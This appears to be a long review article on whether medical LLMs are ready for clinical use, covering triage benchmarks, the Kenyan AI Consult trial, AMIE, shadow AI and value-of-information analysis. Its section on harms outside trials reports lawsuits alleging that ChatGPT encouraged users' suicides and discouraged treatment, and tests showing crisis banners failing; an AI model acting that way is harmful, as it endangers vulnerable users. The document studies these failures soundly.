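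OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. They wrote 60 cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

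The 51.6% comes from only four of the 60 cases. Two describe a man whose asthma has not improved after four uses of his inhaler, and two describe a young man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each patient appears once with test results and once without. ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 28 of 32 answers about asthma and 5 of 32 about ketoacidosis. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no such mistake in 128 answers. The study is good evidence of a problem with one kind of asthma attack, but weak evidence of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general.

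Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the test's format had contributed to the failures. The chatbot had to answer by picking a letter, which patients don't ask for, and it had been told not to ask questions. In their first study, which used their own cases, the format made a large difference in one asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. An early version of the paper attributed the failures to the format rather than the models' ability.

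They then repeated the test with Ramaswamy and colleagues' 60 cases and six models (GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, the same two Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and this time free text did worse instead of better.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
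| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The free-text answers in the last row are less dangerous than they appear. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer was that the patient should check his glucose and ketones at once, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. Two LLMs had to convert each answer into a letter, and they often chose C for this one. A patient who followed the advice would probably still have reached hospital in time. About 60% of all the free-text answers were conditional in this way, because they depended on information that the test didn't provide.

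A physician on the research team also doubted that the asthma case was an emergency, because the man could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues had considered that detail falsely reassuring, and wrote that no experienced clinician would delay. If doctors disagree about the right answer, a chatbot's score depends partly on which doctors chose the answer it is graded against.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues have since narrowed their claim. They now conclude, rightly it seems, that the format strongly affects the measured failure rate, but that they can't separate changes in the models' advice from changes in how the judges scored it. They also tested the models directly and not ChatGPT Health, which may behave differently. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency cases when given the plain versions.

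*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, May 2026) used sparse autoencoders and probes to look for the effect of answer format inside three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. The features that respond to medical content were active while each model processed the patient's story, whichever form of answer it had to give. A probe could also identify the emergencies about equally well in both formats, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. But those medical features were inactive when the model was about to choose a letter. The format therefore seems to matter most when the model turns what it has read into an answer.

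With cases in patients' wording, free text raised the smallest model's accuracy by about 17 percentage points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10. Letters are therefore not misleading in general, and developers can't assume that a finding about format in one model applies to another.

Another of Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings is harder to attribute to the format, because they used the same format throughout. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they hadn't. Nearly all of the shifted answers were still acceptable, but this kind of pressure could matter to the man with chest pain if his wife has told him it's only a pulled muscle.

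### How patients write, and what they do with the answer

Doctors also hear patients exaggerate, hedge and ramble, so it is useful to compare how easily doctors and models are swayed. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five models (GPT-4o and four open models) whether patients in written cases could look after themselves, should see a clinician or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than the individual physicians did.

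The researchers then changed the patients' gender or tone. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points when a case used more emotional, colloquial language. Some of the rewriting may have changed the medical content of the cases, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average across the kinds of change, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed.

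Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. If patients followed this advice, clinics would be busier and some people would have tests they didn't need. The headlines about ChatGPT Health concerned the opposite error, and training a model to avoid one of these errors may well cause more of the other.

Even a model that gives excellent answers may not help the person asking. In a randomized study published in 2026, Bean and colleagues had members of the public work through written medical scenarios with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever other resources they chose. The models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and Mourão and Juliasse point out that this was no better than the control group.

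People may have left out symptoms that mattered, or failed to recognize the right suggestion when the model gave it. A developer who tests only the model will miss either problem. However, the participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it in more detail, or in less. The models are also old. Newer ones often ask for missing information, and in Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of free-text answers included at least one question to the patient. The Bean study doesn't show how much such questions would help.

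The study is discouraging for anyone who hopes chatbots will replace a first visit to the doctor. People who used chatbots were less likely than the control group to identify a relevant condition, and about as good at judging what level of care they needed.

### Nearly 10,000 patients in Kenya

Some of the best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's software, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o. It reads the record as the officer fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. The officer doesn't have to ask for the advice and can ignore it.

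Korom and colleagues (2025) first studied the software over 39,849 visits. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those who did not. But physicians judged the errors from the written records, and software that prompts clinicians to write more can make care look better than it was. Fuller records benefit patients only if clinicians also treat them differently.

The next study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), therefore followed what happened to patients. The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. Researchers who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of family physicians then decided whether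 treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). AI Consult looks very slightly harmful on the unadjusted odds ratio, which was 1.08. (The odds are failures divided by successes, and the odds ratio is the AI group's odds divided by the other group's.) After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI, but chance could explain the difference.

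An adjustment can reverse the direction of a result when the two groups have different mixes of clinics. Here is an invented example with two clinics, one of which treats sicker patients:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

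The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. A fair comparison has to set patients against others at the same clinic. Agweyu and colleagues did this with a model of roughly the following form:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{AI} + u_{\text{officer}} + v_{\text{clinic}}$$

Here *p* is a patient's chance of treatment failure, and *AI* is 1 if the officer had the software and 0 otherwise. The last two terms allow some officers and clinics to have more failures than others, with or without the software. *β*<sub>1</sub> measures the difference associated with the software after accounting for the other terms, and raising *e* to the power of *β*<sub>1</sub> gives the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77.

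The trial's clinics were unevenly represented in the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, that would account for the reversal. The adjusted figure is probably the better guide, but the result is weak evidence of a benefit because its direction depends on the analysis.

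The trial's results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, and the results make an effect that large unlikely. They describe the software as safe. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went into hospital, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. But the investigators accept that these numbers are too small to rule out rare, severe harms.

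AI Consult did improve the records. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had used it. Yet the trial found no clear difference in how officers prescribed antibiotics for patients with fever or treated high blood pressure. The officers could copy the software's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved even if the decisions did not. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which may have left less room for improvement than at a typical clinic.

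### When officers ignored good advice

The Kenyan trial also provides rare evidence on how clinicians judge AI advice in practice. The physicians on the panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had shown a red signal, its most serious warning. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe in 91.8% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%, including 1.1% where it was plainly so.

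The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought that 716 of these 1,000 decisions were unjustified. At least 521 of the unjustified decisions must have involved rejecting some or all of the advice, because the officers followed it fully only 195 times. Since only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe, the officers must mostly have been rejecting advice that the panel considered sound.

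These officers seem to have trusted the software too little, whereas the doctors in the experiments with planted errors showed automation bias, trusting it too much. The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study also left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. Clinicians reviewing a model's advice can therefore reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, and the trial's results may reflect the officers' reluctance as much as the model's ability. However, the panel was judging from the records, and an officer might have had a good, unrecorded reason for ignoring the advice, such as knowing that the patient couldn't afford a test.

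### Chatbots that take the patient's history

Google has tested AMIE, a system that talks to patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), many of whom work for Google, had AMIE take histories from 100 patients at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. It ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. Each patient typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, and it suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor.

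A physician watched every conversation, ready to stop it if the patient seemed distressed or at risk. None had to, but supervisors spoke to patients on three occasions, once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The second matters most for unsupervised use, because a patient at home would have had nobody to add the missing instruction.

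AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know who had written each management plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinic's doctors had received AMIE's suggestions before they saw the patients, so the comparison is not entirely independent. In 52 of the 98 cases analysed, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced the diagnosis that researchers used to judge its accuracy. Its accuracy was still high in the 46 cases where a test confirmed the diagnosis.

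The clinic had screened out emergencies, and the researchers also excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Participants needed a computer because AMIE did not work on phones, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. A hundred uneventful conversations with such a group can't rule out serious errors in one of every hundred conversations. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. It does show that supervised tests with real patients are feasible, and such tests are a sensible step before a larger trial.

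A much larger trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients in China who had been referred to specialists either to talk to a chatbot before the appointment or to go straight to the specialist. Consultations were about 29% shorter for patients who had used the chatbot on their own. Doctors made similar decisions in both groups, so they probably did not save this time by skipping part of their work. The trial doesn't show that the patients were healthier afterwards.

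### Faster notes, but how accurate?

Note-drafting software is the most common clinical use of generative AI in US hospitals, but its trials have mostly measured convenience. In a 2025 trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, investigators randomly assigned 238 physicians to use one of two products or neither. One product cut the time spent on each note by about 10%, and the other made no clear difference. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a pilot trial in Japan in which doctors wrote better notes with an LLM's help than without it, and the notes were no less accurate.

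These results matter to doctors who write notes late into the evening. But a small trial of note quality is unlikely to show how often a draft omits an allergy, how often the doctor notices the omission, and what happens to the patient if nobody notices. Investigators could learn more by comparing a large sample of signed notes with recordings of the consultations, then following up the patients whose notes were wrong.

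### Harms outside the trials

Trials study selected patients for a limited time, but reports from doctors and families can reveal dangers that no investigator was looking for. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. The doctors could not see his conversations, so they could not tell what he had asked or whether the chatbot had warned him.

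Several families have sued OpenAI. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. In January 2026, the mother of a 40-year-old man from Colorado made a similar allegation about her son's death. The families would have to prove these claims. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the California case, arguing that the boy had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

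A lawsuit can uncover a full record of someone's conversations, which a doctor's report often lacks. But neither can show how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many people in similar distress used the same chatbot and were helped, harmed or unaffected. It is also very hard to establish what one person would have done without the chatbot.

Researchers can test part of the danger directly. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a case in which a 27-year-old says he has thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms. When they added normal blood test results, which had no bearing on his risk, the banner appeared in none of the 16. In further cases of suicidal thoughts, it appeared in only 4 of 14. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had.

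OpenAI could fix this fault, and anyone could check the fix by repeating the test. But the trials described here provide almost no evidence on whether such failures lead to deaths. AMIE's investigators excluded people seeking help for their mental health, and Penda's software advises clinical officers, not patients.

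## What waiting costs, and what it buys

Whether a delay saves lives or costs them depends partly on the care that patients get in the meantime.

### The care patients have now

Chan cites a US estimate that links diagnostic errors to about 10% of patient deaths. This suggests plenty of room for improvement, but we can't infer from it how much of that improvement AI would achieve.

In many countries the larger problem is a shortage of doctors. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to Agweyu and colleagues. And in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. A delay is therefore likely to do the most harm where a clinical officer has no senior colleague to ask. But developers train models mostly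 on data from rich countries, so the advice may also be least suited to those places.

Many people already ask chatbots about their health. KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported a similar figure, 34%, from a Pew Research Center survey in June. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to find out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The case for waiting is strongest for this last use, because it is triage without a clinician.

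For some of these people, the alternative to a chatbot is no care. Among those who used AI for health advice, 19% told KFF that a major reason was the cost of seeing a provider, and 18% (38% of those under 30) that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. But most users seem to have other options. The most common major reason was wanting a quick answer (65%), and Kikuchi and colleagues found that use was more common among upper-income adults (48%) than lower-income ones (28%).

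KFF also found that 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health later saw a doctor or other provider. The rest probably include many who had nothing seriously wrong and some who should have seen one. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reports that a Florida man who had survived a blood clot in his lungs sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT's advice had discouraged him from getting treatment and nearly killed him. The claim is unproven, but any harm of this kind would continue even if hospitals waited.

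### Would a hospital ban reduce use or move it?

A ban on AI in hospitals wouldn't affect what patients do at home, and it might not stop the staff. In September 2023, New Zealand's national health service told its employees not to use tools such as ChatGPT for clinical decisions or documentation (McBeth, 2023, *Te Whatu Ora advises against using Generative AI in health*). In 2026, a senior manager there sent a memo threatening mental health staff in one district with disciplinary action for using free chatbots to write patients' notes. The staff's union described the memo in *Threats won’t fix Health NZ’s AI problem. Investment will*, and blamed heavy workloads.

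Other countries have similar problems. Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed US health professionals and administrators, and 40% had come across unauthorized AI tools at work. About one in ten had used one for direct patient care, according to eMarketer. Wolters Kluwer sells software to hospitals, so it has an interest in the result. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed comments that 357 physicians wrote in the winter of 2023–24. Some described using ChatGPT on private accounts to get a second opinion on rare cases or to draft messages to patients. The survey included only physicians who already used AI, so it can't show how common this is.

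*General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,005 UK GPs in January 2025. GPs whose employers had banned generative AI were more likely to use it than those whose employers had not. This doesn't mean that bans encourage use, since only 35 GPs reported a ban and some employers may have imposed one because their doctors were already using chatbots.

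None of these studies measured use before and after a hospital ban, and the closest evidence comes from outside health care. After Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, searches for VPNs, which can hide the country a user is in, jumped on the first working day and fell back over the next three, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Many Italians apparently looked for a way around the ban, though we can't tell how many gave up.

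A ban could greatly reduce use and still increase harm. Suppose a free chatbot does five times as much harm per use as the software a hospital has approved. If the hospital bans that software and more than a fifth of its use moves to the chatbot, total harm to patients rises. Patients also lose whatever benefit the approved software gave them.

Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, think that hospitals that are slow to provide good tools push clinicians towards unauthorized ones. But they warn against moving fast without public trust. The National Health Service in England says a data platform run by Palantir allowed it to treat about 110,000 extra patients in operating theatres. Yet around 60,000 people withdrew their records from such uses over about four months in 2026, and a parliamentary committee told the government to prepare to drop the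 platform. Waiting could prevent a similar backlash against clinical AI if hospitals used the time to consult patients.

### How health economists weigh delay against evidence

Health services often have to decide about a new drug or device before the evidence is good. Economists use value-of-information analysis to estimate how much patients would gain if decision-makers knew more. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) describes four possible decisions. A health service can reject a technology, approve it, approve it while research continues, or allow it "only in research", where patients can get it only by joining a suitable study.

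Restricting a technology to use "only in research" makes sense when it looks promising but general use would prevent the studies that could show whether it works. *Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) explains why this can happen in the UK. After approval, the manufacturer has little reason to pay for a trial, and doctors may think it unethical to give half their patients something else. Approval then benefits current patients but leaves later patients worse off, because they lose the better evidence a trial would have provided.

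Waiting too long and acting too early can both be expensive. *Making Drug Approval Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (Dijk, Krijkamp and colleagues, 2024) converted health gains into money and used hindsight to estimate the losses from decisions about antibody drugs for people in hospital with COVID-19. In January 2021, after encouraging trial results, the US Food and Drug Administration still had not authorized the drugs outside research. Allowing wider use alongside further trials would have been worth about $16 billion more. But a rule based only on the pooled trial results would have allowed wider use even earlier, when the evidence was much weaker, at an expected loss of up to $269 billion.

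In that case, acting early would have been worse than waiting. Dijk and colleagues judged every approach by a version of the one they favour, which they acknowledge could make their favoured approach look better than it is. But their more general point, that "not making a decision should be considered an active decision", is hard to dispute.

The basic quantity in these analyses is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

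$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_d B(d,\theta)\right] - \max_d \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[B(d,\theta)\right]$$

Here *d* is the decision, *θ* is the unknown truth, and *B* is the benefit to patients. The first term is the average benefit if the decision-maker always learned the truth before choosing. The second is the best average benefit from choosing now. No real study can be worth more than the difference, because none removes all doubt.

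### The Kenyan trial as a worked example

The calculation below applies this method to the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, software that gave clinical officers advice from GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 13 fewer failures to one more. The result was not statistically significant, so the calculation is meant only to illustrate the method, not to evaluate the software.

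Suppose our uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on *μ* = 5 failures prevented per 1,000 patients, with a standard deviation of *σ* = 3.57 (the width of the interval, 14, divided by 3.92). The fit is rough, because the middle of the interval is 6, not 5. If the clinics have to choose now, they should use the software, because on average it helps. Perfect information would change that choice only if the software did harm. On this curve, the chance of harm is about 8%, and the average harm in those cases is 1.6 extra failures per 1,000 patients. Multiplying the two gives the value of perfect information, about 0.13 failures prevented per 1,000 patients.

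The exact formula, when *μ* is positive, is:

$$\text{EVPI} = \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) - \mu\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) = 3.57 \times 0.1496 - 5 \times 0.0807 \approx 0.13$$

*φ* is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of that point. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress* used the same method for a mental health app.

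Each patient who attends during the wait loses an expected benefit of 5 per 1,000, while each patient who attends afterwards gains at most 0.13 per 1,000 from the better decision. Waiting therefore does more good than harm only if the later patients outnumber the earlier ones by about 38 to 1 (5 ÷ 0.13). If the same number of patients came every year, the answer from a two-year wait would have to stay useful for 76 years. Agweyu and colleagues tie their results to one version of one model and expect newer versions to do better, so the answer would probably be out of date long before then.

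The ratio halves, to about 19 to 1, if the clinics put everyone who attends during the wait into a trial and half of them get the software. It also depends heavily on the estimate that AI Consult prevents five failures per 1,000 patients. Early results often look better than later ones, and a sceptic might reasonably expect it to prevent only one. With the same standard deviation, perfect information would then be worth about 0.98 prevented failures per 1,000 patients, and waiting would do more good than harm once future patients slightly outnumbered those who went without the software during the wait. So two people who accept the same method and the same trial can still disagree about waiting, because they differ in how far they trust a promising but uncertain result.

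Money makes little difference here. The model cost about four cents per patient, excluding the cost of running the rest of the system, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with the software.

### A rare harm can reverse the answer

The trial counted a death as one treatment failure, the same as a second visit for an unresolved cough. Most people would give a death much more weight. Suppose AI Consult very occasionally causes a severe harm, such as a death that the officer would otherwise have prevented, and we count each one as 100 treatment failures. One such harm per 20,000 patients would then equal five failures per 1,000 patients, which would cancel the whole benefit. If we counted each one as 1,000 failures, one per 200,000 patients would be enough. About 4,700 patients in the trial saw an officer who had the software, so the investigators would probably not have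 seen any cases at either rate.

Suppose that the software either never causes the harm or causes it in one patient in 10,000. For every 1,000 patients, its net effect is as good as preventing five failures if it never causes the harm, and as bad as adding five failures at the higher rate. The table shows how the case for waiting changes as we consider the higher rate more likely, keeping the earlier uncertainty about the benefit.

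| Chance that the software causes the harm | Expected net benefit of using it now, per 1,000 | Value of perfect information, per 1,000 | Future patients needed for each one passed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 0.13 | 38 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 0.38 | 12 |
| 10% | 4.0 | 0.63 | 6 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.38 | 2 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 2.13 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

If we suspect a 10% chance of an unseen rare harm, the ratio falls from 38 to about 6, and the answer from a two-year wait would have to last about 13 years. At 25%, the required time falls to less than four years. At 50%, the software has no expected benefit, so patients lose nothing on average by waiting. The case for delay therefore depends much more on how likely we think the harm is than on the benefit that the trial measured.

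The calculation gives a death the software causes the same weight as a death it prevents. People who think doctors have a stronger duty to avoid causing harm than to prevent it would give more weight to the deaths the software causes, and would wait longer.

### Is interpretability worth the wait?

The same method can put a value on interpretability research. Information is valuable only if it could change a decision, so what researchers find inside GPT-4o would be valuable to a clinic's patients only if it could change whether the clinic uses AI Consult, for example by revealing a dangerous fault that made the clinic stop.

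In the 10% row of the table, a method that revealed half of such faults and never raised a false alarm would have a 5% chance of avoiding a net loss of five failures per 1,000 patients, an expected benefit of 0.25 failures avoided per 1,000. The clinic loses 4 per 1,000 while it waits, so for the wait to break even, future patients would have to outnumber those who go without the software in the meantime by 16 to 1. This is a good reason to fund the research, which costs little relative to the number of patients it could protect, but a poor reason to withhold the software, especially since nobody knows how long the wait would be. The answer could be different for a use where people suspect a serious hidden fault and have no easier way to look for it.

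An analysis of this kind can also show which research to do first. *Artificial Intelligence for Caries Detection*, which assessed software that looks for tooth decay, estimated that better information about how common decay was among the patients was worth up to €6.61, while training the software on more data was worth at most €0.87. Someone who wants medicine to wait for interpretability should be able to explain why it would protect patients better than a larger trial over the same number of years.

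### When adoption is hard to undo

All these ratios apply only if a clinic that starts using the software now either learns nothing more about it or can't stop using it. If the clinic could keep studying the software and stop using it as soon as it proved harmful, using it now would be better than waiting whenever the expected benefit was positive. Patients would get that benefit in the meantime, and the clinic could still use what it learned to decide whether to continue.

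Claxton and colleagues therefore ask whether a technology has costs that nobody can recover if the decision to use it is later reversed. The usual examples are buildings and equipment, but an operation can also be irreversible for the patient. No randomized trial had tested one repair for complex aortic aneurysms, and *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* concluded that using it "only in research" would be appropriate.

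A hospital can switch off software much more easily than a surgeon can reverse an operation. But it may not be able to recover the skills its staff have lost, or the senior posts it cut because the software seemed to make them unnecessary. Patients could then be worse off than before the software arrived, which strengthens the case for waiting.

The need to learn from use is a reason not to wait. Claxton and colleagues note that some evidence, including evidence of rare harms, may appear only when a technology is in wide use. They would even consider approving a technology that they expected to be a poor use of money, if wide use were the only way to do valuable research and the research were worth more than the loss. The Kenyan team faced this difficulty when simulations suggested that they would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths,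 and they decided not to extend the trial. If regulators allowed such software only in small studies, researchers might never be able to answer the most important question in the table.

Approval with research would let clinics use the software while its effects are still being studied. A health service could introduce it at a few clinics at a time, in random order, and compare deaths and hospital admissions at clinics that had it with those at clinics still waiting. Every clinic would eventually get it unless the results were bad. The service would have to plan this from the start, because it can't make the comparison once every clinic has the software.

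It would also have to follow up the patients, as the Kenyan researchers did. A company that runs a consumer chatbot may not do this, so it could learn little about rare harms from wide use alone.

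## What evidence would show readiness

Much of the disagreement about waiting is about facts that researchers could measure, such as how likely a system is to cause rare but severe harm. Developers can gather evidence about these facts in stages, beginning with tests that put no patient at risk. Before each stage, they should decide which results would make them stop, because people can explain away almost any bad result once they have seen it.

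### Before anyone acts on the output

Written cases come first because a triage chatbot can answer thousands in a day. Testers can describe the same heart attack in a hundred ways and see whether the advice changes. These tests can rule out obvious gaps in medical knowledge and any other fault the testers have thought to look for. If the chatbot repeatedly sends home patients whom doctors agree are in danger, the developer should fix the problem before going further. A good score justifies only moving on to a harder test. As Sivanathan and colleagues write, "Benchmark success is therefore not evidence of readiness".

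The harder test is silent running on real cases, with the output hidden from everyone caring for the patients. *The silent trial* describes a non-generative model that looked for blocked kidneys in babies. Its AUROC was 0.90 during development but 0.50 in silent running, which is no better than guessing. The investigators found that the babies' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for this, the AUROC recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91, and no baby received worse care in the meantime.

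LLMs can lose accuracy in the same way. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system built on GPT-4.1-mini that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. For current side effects, it scored 0.92 out of 1 for detection on 263 old notes and 0.72 on 884 new notes during three months of silent running. The later score also covers judgements about severity and cause, so the two aren't strictly comparable. However, the investigators had expected some decline because doctors' notes and the mix of patients change over time.

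A silent trial is informative only if someone finds out what was wrong with the patients. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of these trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the output against the clinical facts on site. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

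Silent running can't fully test a chatbot that questions patients, because what a patient writes next depends on what the chatbot has just asked. Developers could test it partially by having it draft a reply to each message that reaches a nurse advice line, then comparing its drafts with what the nurses did. They should stop if it misses emergencies that the nurses caught, or if its accuracy falls sharply and nobody can explain why. Even a good result doesn't show how people will respond to the advice. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026), a proposal for managing medical AI in hospitals, therefore holds that successful silent running is not enough to justify live use.

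### Supervised use and randomized trials

In supervised use, patients or staff see the output while someone is ready to intervene. Brodeur and colleagues did this carefully with the diagnostic chatbot AMIE. Before the first patient took part, they wrote down four reasons for stopping a conversation, and they paused after ten patients to check that the supervision was working.

This stage can rule out common harms and measure how often people act on bad advice. In an early review of AI Consult, the software in the Kenyan clinics, physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). According to Sivanathan and colleagues, the software gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found that no patient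 had come to harm as a result. If the safety plan had assumed that clinicians would catch nine harmful suggestions in ten, this result should have stopped the project until the developer improved either the advice or the checking.

A randomized trial can then show whether patients do better or worse on average. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the difficulty of choosing what to measure. Deaths matter most, but they have many causes besides the software. A more direct effect of the software, such as whether the doctor chose the right test, is easier to attribute to it but is a weaker measure of patients' health.

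The investigators should also decide in advance how much worse an outcome the trial must rule out. The Swedish mammography trial did this for cancers that screening missed. The Kenyan trial set no such limit for safety, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against reading its results as proof that care with the software was as safe as care without it. A system should not go into wider use if its trial can't rule out a level of harm that doctors and patients had agreed was too large.

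Of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration, only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness, according to a study reported by HealthDay (2026). A rule requiring trials of high-risk systems would therefore change medical practice a great deal, even if it did not mention interpretability.

### Releasing a system in steps

A trial with a few thousand patients misses rare harms, so a developer should release a system to a limited group first. Duke University's health system did roughly this with Scout, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in late 2025 in which Scout cut task time by 37.6% without making the answers less accurate. A few hundred staff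 then used it while security specialists tried to break it. In July 2026 Duke opened it to 8,306 accounts, and the number of weekly users rose from 317 to 1,299 in two weeks.

That last step was large. Yeh and colleagues defined the stages only afterwards, and their study of the release measured how much people used Scout, not whether its answers remained accurate or patients fared better. This may be acceptable for Scout, which only retrieves and summarizes information. But the developer of a system that prescribes should set a pass mark for each step in advance and limit how many patients the system can reach before the next check.

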